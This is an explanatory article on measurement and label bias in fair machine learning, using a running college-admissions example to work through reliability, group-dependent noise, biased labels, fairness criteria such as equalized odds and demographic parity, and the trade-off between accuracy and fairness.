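# Measurement and Label Bias in Fair Machine Learning

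## Constructs, observed data and how measurement differs between groups

A machine learning model finds patterns in records of past cases and uses them to make predictions about new ones. Colleges, banks, hospitals and courts use such models when deciding whom to admit, lend to, treat or release. Fair machine learning is the field that studies whether these decisions disadvantage some groups and how to address it. Researchers in the field usually compare a model's predictions with recorded outcomes for each group. But the records are measurements, and their errors can be more frequent in one group than in another, or go in a different direction. Researchers call it measurement bias when the features (the recorded facts that go into a model) relate to what they stand for differently in different groups. Label bias is the same problem in the label, the recorded outcome that the model learns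 to predict.

Suppose a college wants to admit applicants on ability, so it tries to predict which of them will succeed there. It can't observe ability directly, and no single number captures success at college. It does have test scores, school transcripts and letters, plus the first-year grades of earlier students. So it trains a model to predict first-year grades from the application file and admits the applicants with the highest predicted grades.

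### Four spaces and two assumptions

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, formalized the gap between what such a college wants and what it has. They place people in a construct space, defined by attributes such as ability, where the distance between two people correctly reflects how similar they are for the task. An observation process then maps each person to an observed space, where an IQ score stands in for intelligence and years of experience for job knowledge. The 2016 version had one decision space, which they later split into construct and observed spaces, making four in total.

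| | Construct | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Ability, diligence, grit | Test scores, school grades, a survey score for grit |
| Decisions | How well the applicant would do at college | First-year grade average |

The construct column depends on what a college chooses to consider. One college may care about achievement at the time of admission and another about the potential an applicant was born with, so they would assign the same person different values for the construct.

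A model relates observed features to observed outcomes, but Friedler and colleagues define fairness in terms of the constructs. A rule is fair if any two people within a small distance ε of each other in the construct space receive decisions within a small distance ε′ of each other. This is individual fairness, because it compares people rather than groups.

The simplest way to treat similar applicants similarly is to assume that the data show them as they are. This assumption, called "what you see is what you get", means that some combination of scores and grades reproduces the true distances between applicants up to a small error. The college then only has to treat similar files similarly. If the observation process changes any distance by at most δ, and the decision rule changes any distance by at most δ′, two applicants at true distance d receive decisions no further apart than d + δ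 + δ′. This guarantee works for graded decisions, such as a predicted score, but not for a plain yes or no, because some pair of nearly identical applicants will always fall on opposite sides of the cut-off.

The assumption fails when the observation process works differently for different groups. The paper measures this with group skew, which is the amount the process changes the distances between groups, each taken as a whole, divided by the average amount it changes distances within a group. When this ratio exceeds a chosen threshold, the paper calls it structural bias. Its example is the verbal part of the SAT, the American admissions test, whose questions function differently for African American test-takers. Suppose a test lowers every score in group B by 40 points and leaves the scores in group A unchanged. Distances within each group stay the same, but the distance between the groups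 changes, so the ratio is very large.

When the size of the skew is unknown, no decision rule can guarantee individual fairness, because the rule uses only observed data. An applicant from group B with a score of 600 and one from group A with 640 may be equally able, if the test understated the first applicant's score by 40 points, or they may differ in ability. The college sees the same scores in both cases, so a rule that is fair in either case must give the two applicants nearly the same decision. The skew could also be 80 points, or 10, or run in the other direction, so the same argument applies to every pair of applicants from different groups. Only a rule that gives everyone the same decision remains. Friedler and colleagues exclude that rule as trivial because they require a proper mechanism to use every available decision for someone.

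The college can still guarantee non-discrimination between groups under a different assumption, called "we're all equal". This is the assumption that the groups have nearly the same distribution in the construct space, so any gap in average scores comes from the measurement. If it holds, a rule that gives the groups the same distribution of decisions is non-discriminatory, and the proof requires no assumption about how the observation process changed the data. The mathematics is the same whether the college believes the assumption is factually true or adopts it as a policy, on the ground that differences due to, say, a neighbourhood school should not count against an applicant.

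Each assumption causes harm when it is false. If the groups differ in ability and the college equalises its decisions anyway, members of the stronger group lose places to less able applicants from the other. The college's decisions will also be skewed if it treats scores from a skewed test as accurate.

Friedler and colleagues leave random noise to standard statistical techniques. That seems hasty when the noise is larger in one group. Extra noise in group B's scores changes distances within the group as well as between the groups, so it raises both the numerator and the denominator of the group skew ratio and may barely change the result. Social scientists have long distinguished random noise from systematic skew.

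### Reliability and validity

Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought that distinction into computer science, starting with the example of a person's height. Each reading from a ruler is the true height plus an error. If the errors average out to zero, the mean of many readings converges on the true height. On dating websites, men and women both overstate their height, but men do so more often and by more, and averaging more profiles will never remove this difference.

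A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives about the same result when the construct has not changed. Jacobs and Wallach cite a New York teacher with 26 years' experience who received 6 out of 100 from a statistical model of teacher effectiveness one year and 96 the next. Numerically, reliability is the share of the variance in a measure that comes from the construct rather than from noise. Suppose ability has a variance of 100 in both groups, and the test adds noise with a variance of 25 in group A and 100 in group B. Reliability is then 100/125, or 0.8, in group A and 100/200, or 0.5, in group B, even if the average score is exactly right in both.

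Validity is about whether the measurement captures the right thing, and it comes in degrees. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven aspects, which for the college's test score would run roughly as follows:

- Face validity: the scores look plausible.
- Content validity: they cover the whole of what the college means by ability, and only that.
- Convergent validity: they agree with other measures that have already proved themselves.
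- Discriminant validity: they do not quietly track something else, such as family income.
- Predictive validity: they predict other things that ability ought to be related to.
- Hypothesis validity: they support well-founded claims about ability.
- Consequential validity: the effects of using them are ones the college can accept.

Agreement between measures is weaker evidence of their validity than it seems, because measures can agree by sharing a flaw. Risk scores from COMPAS, a program that American courts use to rate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, would probably agree with other scores that also use arrests in place of crimes. Two admissions tests with the same biased vocabulary would also agree.

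The college can check reliability on its own by testing some applicants twice. Retesting would not reveal a constant 40-point penalty, because the penalty recurs every time. To find it, the college needs to compare scores with a better measure of ability, and it uses the test because it has no such measure.

### Shift and noise, in features and in labels

*Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access* (Garg, Li and Monachou, 2020) includes both failures in one model of college admissions. Each feature of an applicant equals true skill plus an error, θ = q + ε, and skill has the same distribution in both groups. The error is normally distributed, with a mean μ and a variance σ² that may differ by group and by feature. The model can therefore represent both a shift, where μ differs between groups, and extra noise, where σ² does.

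The idealized college in their model knows all these numbers, but it can correct only the shift, by subtracting each group's mean error. It can't remove the variance, because the errors differ from applicant to applicant, so the best it can do is give noisy features less weight. Extra noise therefore lowers class separability, which is how well the best possible classifier can tell future successes from failures within one group. A real college does worse on both problems, because it has to estimate the shift as well as the variance.

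Labels go wrong in the same two ways. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026), on bias in admissions, models a shift in which the recorded label is Y + B, where Y is the true label and B is a perturbation whose average differs between men and women. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) lists as causes of label bias heavier policing of poorer neighbourhoods, illness that goes undiagnosed where medical care is poor, and labels that software has partly filled in.

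In a yes-or-no label, a shift means that mistakes are mostly in one direction, such as successes recorded as failures. Noise means mistakes in both directions. These rarely cancel, so noise also changes the recorded rate unless the true rate is one half. For example, if 20 per cent of students fail and a clerk reverses one record in ten at random, the recorded failure rate is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 26 per cent.

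Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, use "measurement bias" for problems with both features and labels, including cases where every recorded value is accurate. A grade average may be correct and still be a poor measure of student success, because it leaves out kinds of success that some students achieve more than others. A label used in place of a different outcome is a proxy label. The best-known example is the use of a patient's health spending in place of their need for care. Whether grade average, as a proxy for success, produces a shift or noise depends on whether one group achieves the omitted kinds of success more than another.

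| What differs between groups | At the college | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in a feature | Letters that recommend under-represented applicants more weakly (Garg and colleagues) | Height on dating sites, which men overstate more than women do (Jacobs and Wallach) |
| Extra noise in a feature | Letters and transcripts from schools the college does not know (Garg and colleagues) | Income over a fixed one-month window in Britain's benefits system, which misreads people with irregular paydays (Jacobs and Wallach) |
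| Shift in the label | Past ratings that favour one sex on average (*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*) | Diagnoses that doctors miss more often in women, for conditions with self-reported pain (Suresh and Guttag) |
| Extra noise in the label | Grades that rest on fewer courses, say for part-time students | Arrests, which some places record less accurately than others (Suresh and Guttag) |

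More data of the same kind does not help with any of the four. Suresh and Guttag describe an engineer whose smile detector misses women's smiles, and who fixes it by collecting more pictures of women. A colleague collects more data on women for a model that rates job candidates, but the model does not improve, because both the old and new labels are human ratings that undervalue women.

They are right that, with enough data, random noise in a numerical label leaves a model with the same parameters that correct measurements would have given it. But they claim this for random measurement noise in general, and it is not true of noise in a feature. In the formula of Garg and colleagues, the noisier feature gets a smaller weight however many applicants there are.

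### Three fairness criteria and the label they use

A college worried about this will probably run a fairness check. Some common checks use the label and others don't. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) sets out the standard ones. Suppose Y = 1 for a student who succeeds and Ŷ = 1 for a student the model accepts. The true positive rate is the share of successful students that the model accepts, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1). The false positive rate is the share of unsuccessful students that it accepts, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0).

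- Demographic parity requires the same overall acceptance rate, P(Ŷ = 1), in each group.
- Equal opportunity requires the same true positive rate in each group.
- Equalized odds requires the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate.

Fairness criteria are older than machine learning. Designers of educational tests were arguing over rival criteria by the 1970s, as *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2018) recounts. Robert Thorndike proposed that the ratio of people selected to people who succeed should be equal across groups. Richard Darlington proved that this criterion conflicts with an earlier one by Anne Cleary, except in special cases.

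Suppose the college once admitted everyone, and tests its model on that year's students, 100 from each group. In each group, 50 students truly succeeded. The records for group A are correct, but those for group B show only 30 successes, because 20 students who succeeded were recorded as failures. Suppose also that the model treats those 20 like any other recorded failure.

| | Group A | Group B, by the record | Group B, in truth |
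|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | 50 | 30 | 50 |
| Successes accepted | 40 | 24 | 28 |
| Failures | 50 | 70 | 50 |
| Failures accepted | 10 | 14 | 10 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 56% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Accepted overall | 50% | 38% | 38% |

Measured against the recorded labels, the model satisfies equal opportunity and equalized odds exactly. In fact, an able student from group B has a 56 per cent chance of acceptance, compared with 80 per cent for one from group A. The labels distort Thorndike's ratio (the number of students accepted divided by the number who are able) even more, because they reverse which group the model appears to favour. The ratio is 50/50, or 1, for group A. For group B it is 38/30, or about 1.27, using the recorded labels, but 38/50, or 0.76, using true ability.

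*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) reports the same effect in real models that outline regions of a picture. The researchers deliberately corrupted the training outlines for one group. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, they raised the level of corruption from 50 to 75 per cent. The accuracy gap between groups fell from 11.4 to 10.0 percentage points when measured against the corrupted outlines, but rose from 5.5 to 17.0 when measured against the clean ones. Measuring against the corrupted outlines therefore overstated the gap at 50 per cent corruption and understated it at 75 per cent, and anyone who saw only those results would have thought the gap was narrowing.

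Equal opportunity and equalized odds are vulnerable to this by design. A perfect predictor of the label always satisfies them, which Hardt and colleagues consider a strength. That is reasonable when the label is the true outcome, but when the label is biased, a model that reproduces the bias perfectly also passes. They acknowledge that the measurement of the target may be unreliable or biased, and they advise choosing it carefully. They also prove that any test using only group, label and prediction gives the same result for two situations with the same joint distribution of these variables, even if someone who knew how the data came about would call one fair and the other unfair. In the college's table, for example, the middle column would look the same if the record for group B had been correct.

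Demographic parity does not use the label. In the example it is the only one of the three criteria that the model fails, with 50 per cent accepted in one group and 38 per cent in the other. The model would also fail it if the record were right and group B really had 30 successes, but then the failure would be a false alarm, or at least a matter of policy. Which case applies depends on the choice between the two assumptions, and Yeom and Tschantz (2018) proved theorems about this choice in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*. They define a model as amplifying disparity if the gap between groups is larger in its output than in the construct. If the data are accurate, equalized odds rules out amplification, and a perfect model still passes. If the data are not accurate, a model can satisfy equalized odds and still amplify disparity, as the college's does, with an output gap of 12 points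 and a true gap of zero. Demographic parity always rules out amplification, but a perfect model passes it only if the groups are equal. If they are not, demographic parity limits accuracy. With a true gap of 20 points, no model that satisfies it can be right more than 90 per cent of the time, averaged over the two groups.

Neither assumption is likely to be exactly true, and Yeom and Tschantz offer a scale between them. On this scale, α is the fraction of the recorded gap that is real, and the model's output gap may be at most α times the recorded gap. The college's recorded gap is 20 points and its model's output gap is 12, so the model passes if at least 60 per cent of the recorded gap is real. The college has to get α from a source other than its records.

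Fairness constraints that ignore the label, such as demographic parity, do not always solve the problem either. In a lending example in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), demographic parity removed every disparity between groups when the label bias was a linear shift, but not when it was non-linear. Constraints that used the biased label failed in both cases. Hardt and colleagues had already objected that demographic parity determines how many people are accepted from each group but not which ones. In the college example, the college rejected 62 students from group B, 22 of them able, and must accept 12 of the 62 to reach parity. If it picks them at random, about four will be able, and the group's true positive rate will rise only from 56 to about 64 per cent. To do better, the college needs features that distinguish able students from others within group B. If those features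 are noisier for group B, requiring equal acceptance rates will not help the college identify the able students.

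## Theory: what a noisier score does to predictions and selection

If the college knows how noisy its scores are in each group, it can allow for the noise when it predicts an applicant's ability. Economists worked out how in the 1970s, when they tried to explain why employers with no dislike of any group might still treat equally able workers differently. Phelps (1972), in *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism*, described an employer who can test applicants only imperfectly and so uses race or sex as extra information, which economists call statistical discrimination. Phelps mostly considered employers who believe that the groups differ in the average or spread of their skill, and discussed noisier scores for Black applicants only briefly. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, thought noisier scores were the more realistic case, because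 the SAT predicted college grades less reliably for Black students than for white students. Later theorists, such as Chambers and Echenique (2018), follow Aigner and Cain's reading of Phelps.

### The best estimate from a noisy score

Suppose a score y is true ability q plus noise u, where the noise averages zero and does not depend on ability. An applicant scores above the group mean a. How much of the difference should the college believe? If it believes a fraction b, its estimate is a + b(y − a), and the average squared error of that estimate is

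(1 − b)² Var(q) + b² Var(u).

The first term is the cost of ignoring real differences between applicants, and the second is the cost of believing noise. The sum is smallest when b = Var(q) / (Var(q) + Var(u)), which is the reliability of the score. So

best estimate = (1 − reliability) × group mean + reliability × score.

If ability and noise are both normally distributed, no other formula does better. The estimate shrinks towards the group mean, and does so more when the score is noisier.

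In this example, true ability has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15 in both groups. The noise has a standard deviation of 5 in group A and 15 in group B, so reliability is 225/250, or 0.9, in group A and 225/450, or 0.5, in group B. A score of 130 then predicts an ability of 127 in group A but only 115 in group B, while a score of 70 predicts 73 in group A and 85 in group B. People with a true ability of 130 also get an average prediction of 127 in group A and 115 in group B.

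According to Aigner and Cain, this does not discriminate against group B as a group if the employer hires everyone and pays each worker their predicted productivity. Both groups then earn 100 on average. Able workers in group B lose pay, and less able ones gain the same amount.

The result changes if employers dislike uncertainty. Once the employer has seen the score, the remaining variance in ability is Var(q) × (1 − reliability), so the standard deviation is 4.7 in group A and 10.6 in group B. A cautious employer would pay group B less because of the added risk. But Aigner and Cain doubted that this explained much. Large firms can absorb the risk, the least cautious employers would bid up group B's wages, and a large pay gap would give somebody a reason to sell a better test. Black workers at the time earned perhaps 10 to 30 per cent less than white workers with the same schooling, which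 seemed too much for risk aversion to explain. The model also predicts that low scorers in the noisier group will often earn more than low scorers in the other group, and Aigner and Cain knew of no data showing this.

Phelps did not claim to know how much actual discrimination was statistical, but he thought policy should counter it whether or not it was: "Discrimination is no less damaging to its victims for being statistical."

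### A bar on the prediction and a bar on the score

A cut-off also changes the result, because it excludes low scorers, the members of group B who gain from shrinkage, and leaves only those who lose from it. Aigner and Cain thought this case fitted college admissions better than the labour market.

Suppose the college admits everyone with a predicted ability of at least 120. An applicant from group A needs a score of about 122, and one from group B needs 140. About 8 per cent of group A and 3 per cent of group B pass, although 9 per cent of each group has an ability of at least 120. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026) uses the same model for employers deciding which job applicants to call back. In this model, the share who pass is 1 − Φ(t√(1 + V)), where t is the number of standard deviations of ability between the mean and the threshold, V is the variance of the noise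 divided by the variance of ability, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For any threshold above the mean, this share falls as the noise grows.

If the college ignores groups and applies a cutoff above the mean to the raw score, it admits a larger share of group B, because noise spreads that group's scores more widely. A cutoff below the mean reverses which group has the higher admission rate under both rules.

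| Rule | Group A passes | Group B passes |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted ability of at least 120 | 8% | 3% |
| Raw score of at least 120 | 10% | 17% |
| Predicted ability of at least 80 | 92% | 97% |
| Raw score of at least 80 | 90% | 83% |

Despite group B's 17 per cent pass rate on raw scores, its able applicants are less likely to pass than equally able applicants in group A. An applicant with a true ability of 130 clears the raw bar of 120 with a probability of 98 per cent in group A and 75 per cent in group B. With the bar on the prediction, the figures are 94 and 25 per cent. Group B's pass rate on raw scores is high because many of its weaker applicants pass by luck. Even among those of exactly average ability, 9 per cent pass, compared with almost nobody in group A. If success means an ability of at least 120, both rules violate equal opportunity at group B's expense.

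The average ability of the people who pass is also an unreliable guide to how noisy a score is. With a raw bar of 80, that average is 102.8 in group A and 103.3 in group B, so the noisier score appears to select more able people. *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection* (2026) explains that, at a fixed bar, more noise can raise the average ability of those selected, but under normal distributions only if about 80 per cent or more would have passed without noise. At a fixed selection rate, less noise always selects more able people on average.

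### Quotas when one group's scores are noisier

*On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit and Differential Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2021) compares two ways for a college to fill a fixed number of places. A group-blind selector admits the applicants with the highest raw scores, because it does not know how noisy the scores are or is not allowed to use group membership. A Bayesian selector knows how noisy each group's scores are and admits the applicants with the highest predicted ability. When the groups have the same distribution of ability and there are places for fewer than half the applicants, the group-blind selector admits the group with noisier scores at a higher rate than the other group, and the Bayesian selector admits it at a lower rate. When there are places for more than half, both results reverse.

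They then added a quota that requires each group's admission rate to be at least a fraction γ of the other's. Setting γ to 0.8 gives the four-fifths rule in American employment guidelines, and setting it to 1 gives demographic parity. For the group-blind selector, they proved that demographic parity raises the average ability of those admitted at every selection rate except one half, where it changes nothing, and that a weaker quota never lowers this average. For the Bayesian selector, no quota can raise the average, because that selector already makes the best selection possible with the available information.

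In the running example, with groups of equal size and places for one applicant in ten, the four rules give these results:

| Rule | Group A admitted | Group B admitted | Average ability of those admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest raw scores | 6.7% | 13.3% | 120.7 |
| Highest raw scores, with the four-fifths rule | 8.9% | 11.1% | 121.5 |
| Demographic parity | 10% | 10% | 121.8 |
| Highest predicted abilities | 13.3% | 6.7% | 122.2 |

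Under the raw-score rule, the last person admitted from each group scored about 123.6. That score predicts an ability of 121 in group A and 112 in group B, so the college gains by giving the last place in group B to the next applicant from group A. Demographic parity requires some of these swaps, and the Bayesian rule makes more, until the last people admitted from the two groups have the same predicted ability. The quota therefore helps by taking places from group B, but if group B is a disadvantaged minority, people usually expect a quota to give it places. Emelianov and colleagues reply that a selector who is less familiar with a minority will often behave more like the Bayesian one, and that a quota then gives the minority more places.

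Requiring demographic parity lowers the average quality of a Bayesian selector's choices by at most half, provided that average ability is not negative and the noisier group is a minority. This bound is loose, and the loss in the example is only 0.4 points. To achieve parity, the college can keep the order of scores within each group and put the two sets of scores on a common scale. *Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets* (2025) describes this as the best method for colleges that know how noisy the scores are and must admit both groups at equal rates.

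Emelianov and colleagues also tested the rules on the marks of 384,977 candidates in India's 2009 engineering entrance exam. They treated the marks as true ability and added more noise to the women's marks than to the men's. Demographic parity did up to about 20 per cent better than group-blind selection when there were few places and the women's marks were much noisier. When the noise was about equal, it did around 2 per cent worse, because more men had very high marks. The noise was artificial, so the test shows that the theorem's result can hold for realistic mark distributions, but not that real exam marks are noisier for women.

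Many selectors draw up a shortlist and then look more closely. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the work, assumed that the second look reveals true ability. Demographic parity on the shortlist still helps a group-blind selector if the shortlist is barely longer than the number of places, or if it includes more than half of all applicants. For shortlists between these sizes, parity can do harm, though in the paper's simulations the loss never exceeded 2 per cent and the gains reached 40 per cent. Parity on the shortlist can also leave the final selection more unequal than a group-blind shortlist would.

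### Equal noise, unequal errors

Prediction errors can differ between groups even when the noise is the same for everyone. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, showed that this can happen when the groups differ in their true features, even with unlimited data, correct labels and a single linear relationship that holds for both groups.

Shrinkage is again the cause. A linear regression on a noisy feature learns the true slope multiplied by the reliability, which pulls predictions towards a mean. A model without group membership can only use the mean of the whole population, so it overestimates the group below that mean and underestimates the group above it. The gap between the groups' average errors is

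(1 − reliability) × true slope × difference between the group means,

where the reliability is that of the feature in the whole population. No amount of extra data removes this gap.

In their example, two-thirds of people belong to a group with a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.5, and the rest to a group with a mean of 4 and a variance of 1. The outcome equals the true feature, and the noise has a variance of 1 for everyone. Their formulas then give these errors:

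| | Model without group membership | Model with group membership |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, larger group | 0.27 too high | 0 |
| Average error, smaller group | 0.55 too low | 0 |
| Average squared error, larger group | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Average squared error, smaller group | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Difference in prediction for two people who differ only in group | 0 | 1.8 |

If the model can use group membership, it fits a separate intercept for each group and so doesn't over- or underestimate either group on average. Both groups' squared errors also fall, though they remain unequal because the groups' variances differ. But two people from different groups with the same true feature and the same measurement get predictions 1.8 apart. Aigner and Cain described the same dilemma in Phelps's case, where the groups have equal noise and unequal means. Paying people with equal scores the same would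 underpay the group with the higher average productivity, while using group membership would pay equally able people differently, which they called "profoundly disturbing".

The model with group membership also adapts more slowly. If the two groups' means later become equal, the model without membership immediately stops favouring either group. The other model still applies the difference it learned from the old data, and after K new batches of data, about 1/(K + 1) of the original gap remains.

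Khani and Liang tested the theory on three datasets by adding equal noise to every feature, or by leaving features out, which has the same effect as infinite noise. On crime rates in 1,994 American communities, grouped by race, noise widened the gap in squared error. On the final grades of 20,798 law students, noise widened the gap between racial groups only when the model was not given group membership. This fits the theory, since 86 per cent of the students were white and the fitted line lay closer to them. Between male and female law students, whose features had similar means and variances, noise made no difference to either kind of gap. On 649 secondary-school students, noise led the model without group membership to overestimate one sex relative to the other, but the gap in squared error stayed about the same. The pattern held even though none of these datasets meets the assumptions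 of the theorems and the original features already contained noise of unknown size.

Limited data can also make prediction error unequal between groups. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) shows that when both groups share one model, the same mistake in its estimated coefficients can increase prediction error more for one group than for the other, because the groups' features have different distributions.

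### Known noise and normal distributions

These results do not depend heavily on the assumption of normal distributions. When Emelianov and colleagues simulated abilities with uniform, beta and Pareto distributions, demographic parity raised selection quality by up to 60 per cent compared with group-blind selection, and lowered it by at most 0.1 per cent. For yes-or-no outcomes, Chernoff information can measure how well a score separates the two classes without assuming normality. The models also treat applicants as passive. Emelianov, Gast and Loiseau (2022), in *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates*, point out that real candidates react to the selection rule, for example by deciding how hard to prepare.

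Knowing the noise is a much stronger assumption. The college sees only the variance of group B's scores, which is 450. Ability and noise might each contribute 225, as in the example, or ability might contribute 425 and noise 25. Under normal distributions, the scores would look identical in both cases, a point *Outlier Detection Bias Busted* (2024) makes about measurement noise in general. But a score of 130 would predict an ability of 115 in the first case and 128 in the second. Lenders have the same difficulty with noisy credit scores. Khani and Liang suggest measuring features repeatedly to estimate the noise, which the college can do by retesting.

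The formula also needs the group's true mean, which retesting cannot supply. If the test understates everyone in group B by 10 points, every prediction for the group will be 10 points too low. Aigner and Cain set such errors aside, because employers see how their workers perform and competition drives out employers who keep misjudging them. A college, however, sees how the students it admitted perform but not how those it turned away would have performed.

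## Theory: unequal class separability and the conflict between accuracy and fairness

Measurement errors also matter when the outcome is yes or no, such as whether a student passes the first year. If the college's scores separate future passes from future failures less well in one group, even the best possible classifier makes more mistakes in that group. The college can still equalise the rate at which it rejects applicants who would have passed, but only by making more mistakes than necessary in at least one group. *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (Dutta, Wei and colleagues, 2020) proved a version of this result. Most researchers already assumed that fairness reduces accuracy, and Dutta and colleagues wanted to explain why.

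### What the model assumes

In the model, every applicant has an outcome Y, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and true features in the construct space. The college sees only the observed features, X. These come from the true features through a process that may be noisy and may differ by the applicant's group and outcome. The recorded outcome is always correct, so the model covers measurement bias in features but not label errors.

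Dutta and colleagues also assume that if the college could see the true features, the most accurate classifier for each group would satisfy equal opportunity, so accuracy and fairness would not conflict. They therefore assume that measurement causes the conflict, and their theorems do not test this assumption.

The remaining assumptions are simplifications. Half of each group passes, the college knows the exact distribution of features among passes and failures in each group, as if it had unlimited data, and it can use a separate classifier for each group. The most accurate rule is then to accept an applicant whose features are more common among passes than among failures in the same group. The college can trade one kind of error for the other by requiring a higher or lower ratio of passes to failures. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other kind of rule misses fewer passes at the same false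 positive rate.

### Chernoff information

Let P₀(x) and P₁(x) be the distributions of features among failures and passes in group B, and Q₀(x) and Q₁(x) the same for group A. The best classifier for group B makes mistakes where the two distributions overlap, so its error rate is

½ ∫ min(P₀(x), P₁(x)) dx.

This is often hard to calculate but easy to bound. The smaller of two positive numbers is never larger than a weighted geometric mean of them. So for any u between 0 and 1, the error rate is at most ½ ∫ P₀(x)¹⁻ᵘ P₁(x)ᵘ dx. Chernoff information comes from the value of u that makes this bound as tight as possible:

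C(P₀, P₁) = −min log ∫ P₀(x)¹⁻ᵘ P₁(x)ᵘ dx, with u between 0 and 1.

The error rate is then at most ½e^(−C). If passes and failures have identical features, C is zero and the bound is 50 per cent, the same as a coin toss. The statistician Herman Chernoff introduced the measure in 1952 while studying repeated observations. If each applicant has n independent sets of features, the best classifier's error rate falls roughly as e^(−nC). Dutta and colleagues define a group's separability as its Chernoff information.

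The formula is simple for a single score that follows a normal distribution with the same variance σ² among passes and failures. If the two means are d apart, then

C = d² / (8σ²).

The most accurate bar is halfway between the means, and its error rate is Φ(−d/2σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This equals Φ(−√(2C)), so in this special case separability determines the error rate exactly.

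### A worked example

Dutta and colleagues illustrate the theory with exam scores that have a variance of 1 around each mean. The mean scores for failures and passes are 0 and 4 in group A, and 1 and 4 in group B. Separability is therefore 16/8, or 2, in group A and 9/8 in group B. These values give upper bounds on the error rate of 6.8 per cent in group A and 16.2 per cent in group B. The exact rates are much lower, at 2.3 and 6.7 per cent, but the rate is still higher in group B.

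To achieve the exact rates, the college sets a cutoff of 2 for group A and 2.5 for group B. (The paper gives 1.5 for group B, which must be an error, because the midpoint of 1 and 4 is 2.5.) With these cutoffs, an applicant who would have passed is about three times as likely to be rejected in group B as in group A.

Dutta and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that this happens in general, using Chernoff exponents in place of error rates. An exponent is the C in a bound on the error rate of the form e^(−C), so a higher exponent means fewer errors. For scores with a variance of 1, the exponent for missed passes is half the squared distance from the bar to the mean of the passes, and the exponent for false positives is half the squared distance from the bar to the mean of the failures.

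- If C(P₀, P₁) = C(Q₀, Q₁), the most accurate classifiers for the two groups have equal exponents for missed passes.
- If C(P₀, P₁) < C(Q₀, Q₁), these exponents are unequal, and no classifier can raise group B's overall exponent above C(P₀, P₁). Any pair of classifiers that equalises the exponents for missed passes must be less accurate than the best available in at least one group.

The college therefore has to choose which group's classifier to change. The table shows three ways to equalise missed passes, with group A's figures first.

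| Rule | Bars (A, B) | Missed passes | False positives | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate for each group | 2, 2.5 | 2.3%, 6.7% | 2.3%, 6.7% | 2.3%, 6.7% |
| Lower group B's bar | 2, 2 | 2.3%, 2.3% | 2.3%, 15.9% | 2.3%, 9.1% |
| Raise group A's bar | 2.5, 2.5 | 6.7%, 6.7% | 0.6%, 6.7% | 3.7%, 6.7% |
| Move both bars | 2.32, 2.32 | 4.6%, 4.6% | 1.0%, 9.3% | 2.8%, 7.0% |

If the college maximises the worst exponent in either group, subject to equal opportunity, it raises group A's bar. Group B already has its best classifier, so the college can only equalise the groups by rejecting more of the group A applicants who would have passed, which doesn't help anyone in group B. Dutta and colleagues note that people often see this as actively harming the privileged group, and they propose lowering group B's bar instead. That leaves group A's bar unchanged and admits about two-thirds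 of the group B applicants who would have passed but were being rejected. But it also admits many more group B students who go on to fail.

If the groups are the same size, the overall error rate is 4.5 per cent without a fairness requirement. Satisfying equal opportunity raises it to 5.7 per cent if the college lowers group B's bar and 5.2 per cent if it raises group A's. The lowest rate compatible with equal opportunity is 4.9 per cent, with both bars at 2.32. Equal opportunity therefore adds at least 0.4 percentage points to the error rate in this example, and any further increase depends on who the college decides should bear the burden. None of the three options satisfies equalized odds, and lowering group B's bar widens the gap in false positive rates from about 4 percentage points to nearly 14.

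### A moved mean and extra noise

Dutta and colleagues attribute the conflict to noisier measurement of the disadvantaged group, but their example contains no extra noise because scores vary by the same amount in both groups. The only difference is that students who fail score one point higher on average in group B than in group A.

Extra noise can produce the same separability. Suppose the means are 0 and 4 in both groups, but the standard deviation around each mean is 1 in group A and 4/3 in group B. Separability in group B is then 16 / (8 × 16/9) = 9/8. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of about 0.88 to scores like group A's would produce this distribution. As before, the best error rate for group B is 6.7 per cent, and if the college equalises missed passes by lowering group B's bar, the group's false positive rate rises to 15.9 per cent.

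The bars differ, however. With extra noise, the most accurate rule uses a bar of 2 for everyone, and equal opportunity requires a lower bar of 1.33 for group B. In the original example, the most accurate rule holds group B to a higher bar, and equal opportunity requires a single bar. If the law or the college's own policy forbids separate bars, the college could satisfy equal opportunity in the original example with little loss of accuracy. In the noisy version, it could do so only with a bar of 4, which would reject half of the applicants who would have passed.

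A shift that affects everyone in a group equally does not change separability. Dutta and colleagues call a measurement process unbiased when the groups have the same separability, so a test that takes 40 points off every score in group B would count as unbiased. The shift does no harm in their model because the college can lower group B's cutoff by 40 points, but it would do a great deal of harm if the college used the same cutoff for everyone.

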